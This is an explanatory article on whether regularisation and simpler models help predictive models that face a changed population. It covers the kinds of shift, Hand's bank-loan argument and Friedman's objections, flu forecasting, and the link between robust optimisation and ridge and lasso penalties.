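# Regularisation and simpler models as remedies for machine learning that fails when the population changes

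## What changes when a population changes, and what it means to simplify a model

Regularisation is any step in training that steers a model towards simpler or smaller solutions. It is normally used when data are limited, because a model flexible enough to fit every detail of a small sample will also fit details that arose by chance. Practitioners have long hoped that regularisation, or a switch to a simpler kind of model, would also help when a model is applied to cases unlike those it was trained on, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

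A predictive model takes inputs x (a borrower's income and repayment record, a patient's temperature and blood tests) and predicts an outcome y (default, sepsis). Developers fit it to data from a training population, which is a distribution of cases p(x, y), and then use it on a new population, q(x, y). Textbook theory assumes the two populations are identical. The statistician Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, suspected that this assumption is wrong more often than it is right. Even a modest drop in performance can matter. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model trained to predict sepsis from intensive-care admissions of 2008 to 2010. Per 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more septic patient in 2017–2019 than in its own period and raised seven more false alarms.

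### Four kinds of population change

A joint distribution p(x, y) can be factored in two ways. The first is p(x) p(y | x), the distribution of inputs times the probability of each outcome given the input. The second is p(y) p(x | y), the frequency of each outcome times the distribution of inputs among cases with that outcome. Population changes are usually named according to which factor changes.

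**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. Hand lists marketing and advertising among the main reasons why a bank's applicants change. If a campaign brings in younger borrowers, but a borrower with a given age, income and record defaults exactly as often as before, only the mix of applicants has changed. A model that had captured p(y | x) perfectly would need no correction. Hand makes the same point about a diagnostic rule carried from one clinic to another, but adds that only a brave person would claim that the inputs include everything that predicts the outcome and that the model's form can express the true relation, as both conditions require. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, note that a model too simple for the true relation can go wrong under covariate shift. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the training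 cases lie evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line, y = x − 1/6, is never off by more than 1/6 in that range, but at x = 2 it predicts 1.83 when the true value is 4.

**Concept shift** is a change in p(y | x). Lenders commonly count a customer as defaulting after three months of arrears, but Hand imagines a lender raising this to four months when economic conditions change. The same borrower with the same record can then be a defaulter under the old rule and a good customer under the new one.

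**A change in outcome frequency**, which papers call label shift or prior probability shift, changes p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports 36 malignant cases out of 78 in the test data from Duke, 27 out of 103 at Emory, and 447 out of 449 in a third dataset from iCAD. By Bayes' rule, label shift multiplies every patient's odds of malignancy by the same factor. From Duke to Emory the factor is about 0.41, so if nothing but frequency differed, a mass with a 50% chance of malignancy at Duke would have about a 29% chance at Emory. This means p(y | x) changes too, but because the factor is the same for every patient, someone who knows the new frequency can correct for it.

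**A change in subgroup shares** alters the proportions of the groups but leaves the distribution within each group unchanged. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes this as a move from Σ αₖ pₖ(x, y) to Σ βₖ pₖ(x, y), where pₖ is the distribution within group k, and αₖ and βₖ are the group's old and new shares. This can happen, for example, when an urban hospital buys rural primary care practices. If a hypothetical model errs on 5% of urban and 20% of rural patients, raising the rural share from 10% to 40% raises its average error from 6.5% to 11%, although its error rate within each group stays the same.

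A real change in population usually involves more than one kind of shift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems. Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the episode to concept shift, because COVID-19 altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Alert counts are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% between the third week before and the third week after the hospitals' first COVID-19 case. They did not measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which also changed the mix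 of patients by leaving sicker ones in the beds.

If a population may change in any way, no method helps, because the new population could reverse every outcome and make the best model from the old one the worst. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any learning system, since nothing can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Castro and colleagues go further and call learning from the training set arguably pointless when one can assume nothing about how the populations differ. Any claim that simpler models perform better in a new population therefore rests on an assumption, stated or not, about which changes are likely.

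### Overfitting is a different failure

A model overfits when it reproduces the accidents of its sample instead of the population behind the sample. Hand separates this from the case of a model that describes its training population faithfully and then faces another one. A small piece of bookkeeping keeps the two apart:

error in the new population = error on the training sample + (error in the training population − error on the training sample) + (error in the new population − error in the training population)

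Overfitting appears in the first bracket. It shrinks as data accumulate, and developers can estimate it by testing on cases they set aside. The second bracket measures the effect of the population change. More data from the old population will not generally shrink it, and a held-out test will not reveal it, because the held-out cases also come from the old population. A ten-variable rule that a lender fits to ten million past loans should overfit very little, but it may still fail next year if the population changes.

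Simplification addresses the first bracket, and hardly anyone doubts that it can work there. The argument is over the second.

### The bird photographs

The standard example of failure under population change comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a waterbird on land.

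A rule that ignored the bird and looked only at the scenery would score 95% on those pictures. If each kind of bird had an even split of backgrounds, the same rule would do no better than chance. The background is an unstable feature because it predicts the outcome in training but may not do so later. The bird's shape is a stable feature. Papers often call unstable features "spurious" and stable ones "core". In a medical example from *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a model learns that a doctor's order for a lactate test signals sepsis, which works until the hospital starts to require the test more often.

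Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the usual way. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four bird-and-background groups. If a new population consisted only of that group, the model's error would rise from 2.7% to 40%.

In the waterbird example, the kind of change depends on which inputs the model uses. If the model uses the whole picture, an increase in waterbirds on land is a change in the mix, because the bird remains visible and its label stays the same. The same increase is concept shift for a model that uses only the background. Simplifying a model by dropping inputs can therefore turn a mild kind of change into a severe one, or do the reverse if the dropped input is the unstable one.

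The other complication is that the network classified every training photograph correctly, including those in the rare groups. It failed on the worst group only when tested on new photographs, so part of the problem was overfitting in groups with very few examples. When the new population contains the same groups as the training data in different proportions, overfitting and failure due to population change overlap, and a remedy for overfitting can help. If the training data had contained no waterbirds on land, the network could not have overfitted that group.

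### How to make a model simpler

Training usually means a search for the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers in the model, that make the average error on the training data as small as possible. In a linear rule these are the coefficients, the weights on the inputs. A penalty changes the target of the search:

minimise: average training error + λ × penalty(θ)

The penalty strength λ sets how much simplicity counts against fit. At zero the penalty drops out. As λ grows without limit, the coefficients of a linear rule shrink to nothing and the rule predicts the same for everybody. Two penalties dominate practice:

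- ridge: penalty(θ) = Σ θⱼ², the sum of the squared coefficients
- lasso: penalty(θ) = Σ |θⱼ|, the sum of their absolute sizes

Ridge shrinks all the coefficients but keeps every input, whereas lasso can remove weak inputs altogether. For example, suppose a linear rule with squared error and two uncorrelated inputs on a common scale has unpenalised coefficients of 2 and 0.3. With λ = 1, ridge divides each coefficient by 1 + λ, which gives 1 and 0.15. Lasso subtracts λ/2 from the size of each and stops at zero, which gives 1.5 and 0.

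Weight decay, a penalty used in neural networks, is closely related to ridge. The bird classifier was trained with this type of penalty at the usual strength, λ = 0.0001, and still fitted its training data perfectly, so the presence of a penalty is weak evidence of how much a model has been simplified.

Other methods change the search and keep the formula the same. Early stopping ends training before the model has fitted the training data as closely as it could, typically when error on held-out cases stops falling. Sagawa and colleagues used a cruder version, training for one pass through the bird photographs instead of the 300 in their standard run. Dropout switches off a randomly chosen share of a network's internal units at each training step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. All the units are switched back on when the network is used.

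The oldest approach is to choose a simpler structure from the start. A developer can use fewer input variables, or use a linear rule, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, is simpler when it has fewer questions. Hand describes an extreme case, a classifier called 1R that picks a single variable, divides it into ranges and assigns one class to each range.

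Some learning methods also settle on simple functions when nobody has set a penalty, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

### Bias, variance and the meaning of "simple"

The classical defence of all these devices rests on a split of the expected error. Imagine drawing the training sample afresh many times and refitting the model each time. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth; variance is the scatter of the predictions around their own average. For squared error, at any given input,

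expected error = bias² + variance + noise

where the noise is the part that no model can predict. A simpler model usually has more bias and less variance, and with few data the exchange is often a good one.

The calculation assumes that the true relation does not change. In the earlier example, ridge shrank a coefficient of 2 to 1. If the data are so plentiful that variance no longer matters, the penalty only adds error in an unchanged population. If the relation weakens, so that the right coefficient in the new population is 1, the penalised rule is exactly right and the unpenalised one is off by 1. If the relation strengthens to 3, the penalised rule is off by 2 and the unpenalised one by 1. The penalty reduces error whenever the new coefficient is below 1.5, but the training data cannot be used to tell whether it will be.

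Simplicity can also be measured in several ways, which can rank the same rules differently. Measures include the number of parameters, the total size of the coefficients, and the description length, which is the number of bits needed to write the rule down. Suppose ten inputs are near-copies of one another. A rule that puts a coefficient of 1 on one of them predicts almost the same as a rule that puts 0.1 on each. The single-input rule is simpler by parameter count, but its ridge penalty is 1, compared with 0.1 for the ten-input rule, so ridge favours the ten-input rule. The lasso penalty is the same for both. The choice matters when the population changes. If the input used by the single-input rule breaks, that rule may lose all of its signal, while the ten-input rule may lose only a tenth.

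Parameter count can also understate a model's complexity. The curve y = a sin(bx) has two parameters, but with a large enough b it can pass through any number of suitably placed points. Its complexity is in the digits of b, which a description length would count.

### Error reached and rise in error

The result of comparing simple and complex models under population change often depends on whether the researcher reports each model's error in the new population or its rise in error. The rise is the error in the new population minus the error in the training population.

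In an invented example, model A's error rises from 10% to 15% when the population changes, and model B's rises from 13% to 16%. B is more stable because its error rises by three points rather than five, but A is still the better model to use because it makes fewer mistakes in the new population. Researchers who reported only the rise in error would recommend the wrong model.

The same distinction appears in theory. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) seeks to bound the error in the new population using the error in the training population and a measure of how far the populations differ. A model can do well on one of these quantities and badly on the other.

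The rise in error still matters when a future change may be larger than the one measured. If each model's error rose in proportion to the size of the change, A and B would both reach 17.5% under a change 1.5 times as large. Under a change twice as large, A would reach 20% and B 19%.

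## The case for simpler models

Hand makes the case for simple models in four steps:

1. The first steps of modelling win most of the accuracy that the inputs can offer.
2. Later steps capture smaller details of the training population.
3. The gross features of a population are more likely to persist than its details.
4. When the population changes, a complex model's advantage over a simple one is therefore the first thing to disappear.

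He supports the claims about early and late steps with algebra and published error rates. He relies mostly on plausibility and one set of bank loans for the claim about persistence.

### Diminishing returns

Hand's algebra concerns a numerical outcome and d inputs. Each input has correlation τ with the outcome, each pair of inputs has correlation ρ, and every variable has a variance of 1. V(d) is the variance in the outcome that the d inputs leave unexplained. His expression for it simplifies to

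V(d) = 1 − dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

With τ = 0.5, the inputs jointly explain the following shares of the variance:

| Number of inputs | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| 4 | 100% | 40.0% | 27.0% |
| 10 | impossible | 45.5% | 27.5% |
| no limit | impossible | 50.0% | 27.8% |

When ρ is 0.5, the second input adds 8.3 percentage points to the variance explained, the third 4.2 and the fourth 2.5. Each would be as informative as the first if used alone, but most of its information duplicates what the model already has. Hand remarks that at ρ = 0.9 the first input explains almost all of the variance in the outcome. In fact, it explains nine tenths of the variance that these inputs can explain. About 72% of the total variance stays unexplained however many inputs one adds.

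In practice analysts pick the strongest inputs first, so Hand expects the early steps to account for an even larger share of the improvement than in his example. In *Comment*, a reply published alongside Hand's paper, Friedman (2006) objects that inputs of this kind add little to any method, old or new. The algebra shows why a tenth input may not be worth having, but not whether a curved rule using the first nine would do better than a straight one.

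Hand's evidence on that question comes from ten datasets, which he drew at random from a collection of published comparisons. For each he took three error rates: that of the default rule, which assigns every case to the commonest class; that of linear discriminant analysis, a way of fitting a linear rule that dates from the 1930s; and the lowest that he could find for any method. He then worked out how much of the attainable gain the linear method achieves:

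(default error − linear error) / (default error − best error)

On the Pima dataset the three rates were 35.0%, 22.1% and 19.8%. The linear rule achieved 12.9 of the 15.2 percentage-point reduction, or 85%, its lowest share on any of the ten datasets. On seven of them its share was above 90%. The best rate is the lowest from many researchers' attempts on the same data, so luck probably makes it look a little better than it should.

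### Why the exact weights often matter little

Similarly, among linear rules that use the same inputs, very different weights often predict almost equally well. Statisticians call this the flat maximum effect. Hand gives an informal proof in which all the inputs are scaled to have variance 1. The correlation between any weighted average of the inputs (with weights that are never negative and sum to 1) and their plain average can't be lower than the smallest row average in the table of correlations between the inputs.

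With ten inputs and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, each row average is (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 0.55. At a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the floor rises to 0.91. Most weightings have correlations far above the floor. With pairwise correlations of 0.5, a rule that weights the ten inputs in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 has a correlation of 0.99 with the rule that weights them equally, so the two would rank loan applicants in nearly the same order.

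The psychologist Dawes proposed using equal weights in practice in the 1970s. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, recall that researchers who preferred "optimal" models with many parameters disbelieved such results. Using equal weights still requires some knowledge, because somebody has to choose the inputs and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Hand's proof assumes these directions are known, since it rules out negative weights.

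The effect matters for population change because a lender who loses little accuracy today by spreading the weight across variables may as well do so as a precaution. Hand quotes another statistician, Hoadley, who advises modellers to let no variable dominate, since any variable's relationships may change later. Whether this helps depends on the change. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have true coefficients of 3 and 1. A perfectly fitted rule uses 3 and 1, while an equal-weight rule uses 2 and 2 and so adds 2 to the squared error. If the coefficients swap places in the new population, the fitted rule adds 8 and the equal-weight rule still adds 2. If they change to 4 and 0 instead, the fitted rule adds 2 and the equal-weight rule adds 8.

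Gigerenzer and Brighton later used the bias-variance decomposition to defend simple rules of thumb, or heuristics. They argued that a rule with no fitted parameters may be biased but has no variance. Katsikopoulos and colleagues, who include Gigerenzer, rely on the same reasoning. It is sound when data are limited, but it would apply equally to a population that never changed. Extending it to a new population requires the further assumption that relationships there will tend to weaken or change places, as in the swap above, and won't grow more unequal.

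### The bank loans

Hand's evidence that details fade comes from data on 92,258 customers who took out 24-month unsecured personal loans from a major UK bank between January 1993 and November 1997. He had 17 predictor variables for each, and 8.86% turned out to be bad customers.

He fitted a simple rule, linear discriminant analysis, and a complex one, a decision tree, to the odd-numbered customers among the first 5,000. He then applied both, unchanged, to the even-numbered customers up to the 60,000th. He weighted the errors so that the two classes counted equally in total, which made missing one bad customer about as serious as rejecting ten good ones.

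The tree began with the lower cost, but its lead faded, most visibly from around the 40,000th customer. A bank can't be sure that a 24-month loan is good until the 24 months are over. If it waited for an unbiased sample of 5,000 finished loans, it would start using its new model at about the time the 40,000th customer applied. By then, the tree would have lost most of its advantage.

The comparison was well designed in that no customer was used for both fitting and testing, so the tree's early lead was real. Both rules also stayed fixed, so overfitting can't explain why the gap between them narrowed; the customers must have changed. But the comparison covers only one dataset and one tree, whose size Hand does not give. The tree had only about 220 bad customers to learn from, if the overall rate held among the early customers. Hand reports that the tree's lead faded as its cost rose by more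 than the linear rule's, but he does not claim that the linear rule became clearly better.

Hand's four steps don't predict that the linear rule would beat the tree. When there are two classes and two rules disagree about a customer, exactly one of them is right. If the tree and the linear rule disagree on 10% of customers and the tree is right about 60% of those, its error rate is 2 percentage points lower. If the details behind the tree's decisions then turn into noise, it will be right about half of the disputed customers and the two rules will tie. For the linear rule to win, the details have to reverse, so that the tree is usually wrong when they disagree. Hand's argument therefore supports the claim that simple models lose little under population change, but showing that they do better requires an explanation of why the details would reverse.

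Some users may prefer a simpler model even if it only matches the performance of a complex one. Hand notes that people often need to understand a classification rule, and that in credit scoring the law sometimes requires it. He also extends the argument to population changes that have nothing to do with time. For example, a bank learns how loans turn out only for the applicants it accepted, but it wants a rule for everyone who applies. He considers it pointless to extract subtle information from such a distorted sample.

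### The exchange with Friedman

Friedman accepted most of Hand's premises but rejected his conclusion that progress in classification had been largely an illusion. One of his objections concerns how Hand measured gains on the ten datasets. On the dataset called Segmentation, the default rule errs in 76% of cases, linear discriminant analysis in 8.3% and the best method in 1.4%. By Hand's measure the linear rule achieves 91% of the attainable gain, but it makes nearly six times as many mistakes as the best method. On six of the ten datasets it makes at least 45% more mistakes than the best method. Friedman gives the example of a machine that reads zip codes. If it makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle misdirected mail.

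Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, answered that both measures are correct and suit different problems. He agreed about the zip codes because he imagined the distributions there are fairly static. Where populations change quickly, he would put little trust in even a tenfold improvement from an error rate of 0.1% to 0.01%. A shift that added half a percentage point to both error rates would leave them at 0.60% and 0.51%. But this reply depends on the shift raising both error rates by about the same amount. If they grew in proportion instead, the tenfold advantage would remain.

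Friedman also thought that error rates hide much of the benefit of flexible methods. To classify a borrower correctly, a model only needs to put the probability of default on the right side of a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a model that estimates 51% and one that estimates 95% make the same decision. The difference matters to a lender that wants to rank its customers or know their actual risk, and Friedman expected modern methods to do distinctly better at these tasks. Hand accepted that they might, but added that better estimates for last year's population are still vulnerable to drift.

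The most important objection for population change concerns what "simple" means. Friedman agreed that the remedy for unrepresentative data is to fit them less closely, but almost every modern method has a setting, such as a penalty strength, that lets modellers simplify as far as they like. A heavily pruned tree and a linear rule both capture broad features of the population, though somewhat different ones. Friedman saw no reason to expect either to stay accurate longer unless one knows how the population will drift. Older methods can even be too flexible. Plain linear discriminant analysis, for example, fails completely when there are more inputs than training cases, as in much of bioinformatics.

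Hand conceded that the amount of simplification built into an old method is not necessarily the right amount. He replied that a modeller who has no idea how much is needed has no reason to expect the adjustable method to do better. The two men agreed that a modeller who suspects drift should simplify more than the training data suggest, but still disagreed about whether to do so by choosing an old method or by adjusting a new one. Friedman has the stronger argument on that point, because Hand's four steps give no reason to prefer a linear rule to a small tree.

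Another discussant, Stine, had asked for more examples in which complex models fail. Hand said he was in a Catch-22, because if he had shown a linear rule beating a complex one under dramatic drift, critics could have built a still more elaborate model to track that drift, and it would have won. He claimed that "simple is better" for problems whose peculiarities the modeller has not noticed. No single case can settle that claim, so a fair test would apply standard methods to many changed populations without adapting the methods to the change.

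Gayler, a discussant with experience in credit scoring, gave Hand's view some support. Gayler reported that lenders regularly investigate new methods but seldom adopt them, even though a small gain in accuracy would be worth a great deal of money. This is consistent with Hand's view, but it could also be because lenders can explain the old methods.

### Are details less stable?

Details could be fragile because they change more often than gross features, as Hand assumed, or because a change of the same size does more harm when it affects details. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) studied the second possibility in *Statistical Learning under Heterogenous Distribution Shift*.

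In their theory a model predicts an outcome from a simple input s and a complex input c, and the true relation is a sum, f(s) + g(c). "Simple" means that the family of functions from which the learner picks f is smaller than the family for g. The populations differ only by covariate shift, for which the usual guarantee is

error in the new population ≤ ν × error in the training population

where ν is the largest factor by which any combination of s and c becomes more common. (Error here means squared error beyond the unavoidable noise.) Simchowitz and colleagues prove a bound that separates the parts:

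error in the new population ≤ 2 × (ν × training-population error in f + ν꜀ × total training-population error)

Here ν꜀ is the largest factor by which any values of the complex input alone become more common. Suppose the total error is 0.10, of which the simple part contributes 0.01, and that ν = 20 and ν꜀ = 2. The usual guarantee bounds the error at 20 × 0.10 = 2.0, and the new one bounds it at 2 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8. The new bound is lower because the learner can learn the simple part accurately from little data, so a large shift in that part magnifies only a small error.

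In practice, the researchers treated one feature as simpler than another if a model predicted it, or a task built on it, with less error when nothing had shifted. They then shifted one feature at a time. In photographs of celebrities, networks had to detect combinations of baldness (simple) and big lips (complex), and changing the share of bald people hurt performance less than changing the share of people with big lips. A simulated robot arm coped better with a wider range of object masses, the simpler feature, than with a wider range of joint damping. On the bird photographs, accuracy fell less when the proportions of backgrounds changed than when the proportions of bird types did. The bird comparison is less clean because the bird type is also the outcome, and because background is a simple feature that can also be unstable.

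These results support a weaker claim than Hand's. They provide no evidence for his third step, which is about how often details change in real populations, and they don't cover concept shift. Simchowitz and colleagues also compared shifts in different features within a single model, rather than simple models with complex ones. Their mechanism even suggests a different remedy, which is to collect more data from the training population. Complex features are fragile in this theory because the model has learned them imperfectly. With enough data, the error that a shift magnifies would shrink towards zero, whereas dropping the complex feature would lose g(c) altogether.

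### Forecasting flu from one number

A simple rule has recently outperformed a complex model, Google Flu Trends, at forecasting influenza. The model estimated the percentage of visits to American doctors that were related to flu, using 45 variables that Google's engineers had selected from 50 million search queries. They trained it on data from 2003 to 2007, and in a test on 2007–2008 its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. Then it missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google enlarged the model to about 160 variables, but it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, and Google closed it in 2015.

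Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends' published estimates with a rule that has no parameters and predicts that this week's percentage will equal last week's official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. Part of that difference arises because the rule used official figures that health authorities had revised after first releasing them. In the weeks for which the first releases survive, the average error was 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

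The rule is extremely simple and uses extremely recent data, and its advocates tend to recommend simplicity and recency together. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development says in *Director Emeritus Gerd Gigerenzer* that reducing complexity and ignoring past data is rational in fast-changing environments. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested a rule that repeats the figure from the same time a year earlier, which likewise uses one number and has no parameters. It missed the swine flu, and its average error was 0.73, nearly twice that of Google's model. The two rules are equally simple, so recency must account for the difference between them.

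Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, explains why. Suppose a series fluctuates around a constant mean, with independent noise of variance σ² each week, and the mean then jumps by Δ. A model with the old mean built in will be off by Δ every week until someone corrects it, so its expected squared error becomes σ² + Δ². The last-value rule is off by Δ only in the week of the jump, because the next prediction is based on a figure that already includes it. However, the rule also carries over the previous week's noise, so its expected squared error is otherwise 2σ². It is therefore more accurate after a jump larger than σ, and less accurate when the mean is stable. The model that always predicts the old mean is about as simple as a model can be, yet it does worse after such a jump. Castle concludes that the flu rule did better because it adapts. She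 adds that it can't keep up with exponential growth, since if cases double every week, it will always predict half the true number.

If adaptability was what counted, complex models should also do well when they are kept up to date, and several have.

- Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, re-estimated a model of past flu levels every week and then added Google's estimates to it. The addition cut the average error by between 16.0% and 52.7%. The largest gain came when the model had only four weeks of history to learn from, which is a weak baseline; with 16 weeks the gain was 21.3%.
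- Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, using official and Google figures from the previous three weeks. The error fell by 44% overall and by 80% in the 2012–13 season, when Google's model had done especially badly.
- *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States* describes a regression on search data, health records and past flu levels that uses a penalty and refits itself as new figures arrive. It outperformed both Google's model and a forecast from the previous 52 weeks of official data.

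In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues agreed that the relation between simplicity and adaptability needs systematic study. They also tried improving the rule by projecting the latest trend forward, which reduced the average error only slightly. Castle had argued that strict statistical selection prevents overfitting, since an analyst who screens 10,000 irrelevant variables at a significance level of 0.0001 will keep only about one. Katsikopoulos and colleagues replied that Google's model failed even though Google had cut 50 million search terms to 45. But overfitting may not have caused that failure, since people may have begun to search for flu for new reasons, such as alarming news reports.

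Other evidence for heuristics comes partly from outside epidemiology. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 97 comparisons in which complex forecasting methods had on average 27% more error than simple ones. They also describe a rule that managers use, which counts a past customer as still active if the person has bought anything in the last nine months. Like the flu rule, it relies on recent behaviour. Its error was 23% at an airline and 17% at a clothing firm, compared with 27% and 25% for a standard statistical model. At an online CD retailer, the two kinds of method tied. As a counterexample, Castle points to the M4 forecasting competition, which a highly complex model won.

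Forecasting by repeating the latest figure is possible only where outcomes are known quickly. Flu statistics are about a week old when they come out, while Hand's bank had to wait two years to learn whether a 24-month loan was good. Such a lender has to choose its model before it can see how its customers have changed.

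## The case for penalties as protection against bounded changes

Hand's argument depends on a guess about which features of a population will fade. A different argument for simplification requires only a limit on how far the inputs can move. Ordinary training with a penalty can often find the linear rule that performs best under the worst change within that limit. The limit sets the strength of the penalty, and the kind of penalty depends on how change is measured.

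### The worst case in least squares

Let X be a table with a row for each case and a column for each input, y the list of outcomes and b the list of coefficients. Least squares looks for the b that makes the residual vector y − Xb as short as possible, where the length ‖·‖ of a vector is the square root of its sum of squares. Now suppose that the inputs change from X to X + Δ. The modeller doesn't know Δ, but does know that its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries, is at most ρ. Then

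largest possible ‖y − (X + Δ)b‖ = ‖y − Xb‖ + ρ‖b‖

El Ghaoui and Lebret worked on this problem in the 1990s. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) proves a general version in two steps. Here r denotes the original residual vector y − Xb.

1. No allowed change can do more damage than this. The new residual vector is r − Δb, and by the triangle inequality its length is at most ‖r‖ + ‖Δb‖. The length of Δb is at most the Frobenius norm of Δ times ‖b‖, which is at most ρ‖b‖.
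2. One allowed change does exactly this much damage. Let the entry of Δ for case i and input j be −ρ rᵢbⱼ / (‖r‖‖b‖). The Frobenius norm of this table is ρ, and Δb equals −ρ‖b‖ times r/‖r‖. The new residual vector therefore points in the same direction as r and is longer by ρ‖b‖. (If the rule fits perfectly, so that r is zero, any vector of length 1 can replace r/‖r‖.)

For example, take b = (3, 4), so that ‖b‖ = 5, and ρ = 0.1. The worst change adds 0.5 to the length of the residual vector. Suppose there are two cases, with residuals of 1.6 and 1.2, so that ‖r‖ = 2. The worst Δ lowers the first case's inputs by 0.048 and 0.064 and the second's by 0.036 and 0.048. The predictions fall by 0.4 and 0.3, the residuals grow to 2.0 and 1.5, and that length becomes 2.5.

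A rival rule with ‖b‖ = 1 and a residual length of 2.3 fits the training data less well, but its worst case is only 2.4. The rival has the better worst case whenever ρ is above 0.075.

The formula differs slightly from ridge regression because neither term is squared. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, note that the squared and unsquared problems coincide once the penalty strength is adjusted. For ridge, setting the derivatives to zero shows that a rule that minimises ‖r‖ + ρ‖b‖ also minimises ‖r‖² + κ‖b‖², with κ = ρ‖r‖/‖b‖. If the rule in the example were the solution, κ would be 0.1 × 2/5 = 0.04. Because the conversion depends on how well the rule fits, a modeller can't tell from the penalty strength alone how large a change a ridge model can withstand.

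### How the allowed changes determine the penalty

The Frobenius limit applies to the whole table, so a large change in one input leaves less room for changes in the others. Xu and colleagues instead limit each input separately, which suits inputs that come from noisy measurements with known margins of error. If the column for each input can change by a vector of length at most c, the worst-case residual length is

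‖y − Xb‖ + c Σ|bⱼ|

The added term is the lasso penalty. Every column can now change by the full amount in the most damaging direction, so the damage adds up across inputs. For b = (3, 4) and c = 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If some inputs are noisier than others, each coefficient gets its own penalty weight cⱼ. Allowing both a separate change in each column and a further change in the whole table gives both penalties, a combination called the elastic net.

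This result also explains why the lasso drops inputs. Suppose the columns have length 1. The lasso gives an input a coefficient of zero when the association between its column and the residuals, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is no larger than c. A change of size c could then erase that association. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) concludes that the best strategy under such perturbations is to rely only on the most stable features. "Stable" here means that the association is too strong for small measurement errors to erase. Such an association may still not persist in the new population. In the bird photographs, for example, a change of size c would not erase the association between scenery and label if c is small.

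Some natural limits on change don't correspond to any penalty. Suppose each number in the table may be wrong by up to ρ, independently of the others. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the worst-case residual length then lies between ‖r‖ + ρ Σ|bⱼ| and ‖r‖ + √m ρ Σ|bⱼ|, where m is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, the added terms differ by a factor of 100. They also prove that when the equivalence fails, the worst-case solution may not match the penalised one at any penalty strength. The match can be restored by minimising the average absolute residual instead of the residual length, because the same limit then adds exactly ρ Σ|bⱼ|, or 0.7 in the running example.

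### From altered tables to altered populations

These results concern changes to one particular table. A new population contains new cases, so the argument needs a distance between distributions. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2022) describes the Wasserstein distance as the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. The simplest form, order 1, is the average distance moved across all cases. It equals 0.1 if every borrower's income moves by 0.1 units, and also if a tenth of the borrowers' incomes move by 1 unit. Order 2 is the square root of the average squared distance, which gives long moves more weight. It is still 0.1 for the first change but 0.32 for the second.

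A Wasserstein ball of radius α contains every distribution within distance α of the training sample. Other definitions of distance can exclude too much. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, for instance, compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same cases, so a ball around the sample contains only distributions that reweight the cases already in it. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that such a ball cannot contain a continuous population distribution, whereas a Wasserstein ball can.

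Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, prove an exact result for linear classifiers. It applies to a ball of order 1 and to losses whose steepness has a maximum L that they approach for extreme scores. The logistic loss, which is common in credit scoring, is one example, with L = 1. If labels stay fixed, then

worst average loss in the ball = average training loss + α × L × (a norm of the coefficients)

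The argument has two steps, similar to those for least squares. Moving a case by a distance t can raise its loss by at most t × L × the norm, so an average move of α can raise the average loss by at most α × L × the norm. A population can come arbitrarily close to this bound if a very small share of its cases moves very far. The penalty therefore protects against such strange populations, as well as against one in which every case moves a little.

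The norm depends on how the modeller measures the distance between two cases. With β = (3, 4), L = 1 and α = 0.1, three common choices give these results:

| Distance between two cases | Penalty | Amount added |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | α√(Σβⱼ²), ridge-type | 0.5 |
| Largest change in any one input | α Σ\|βⱼ\|, lasso | 0.7 |
| Sum of the changes in all inputs | α × largest \|βⱼ\| | 0.4 |

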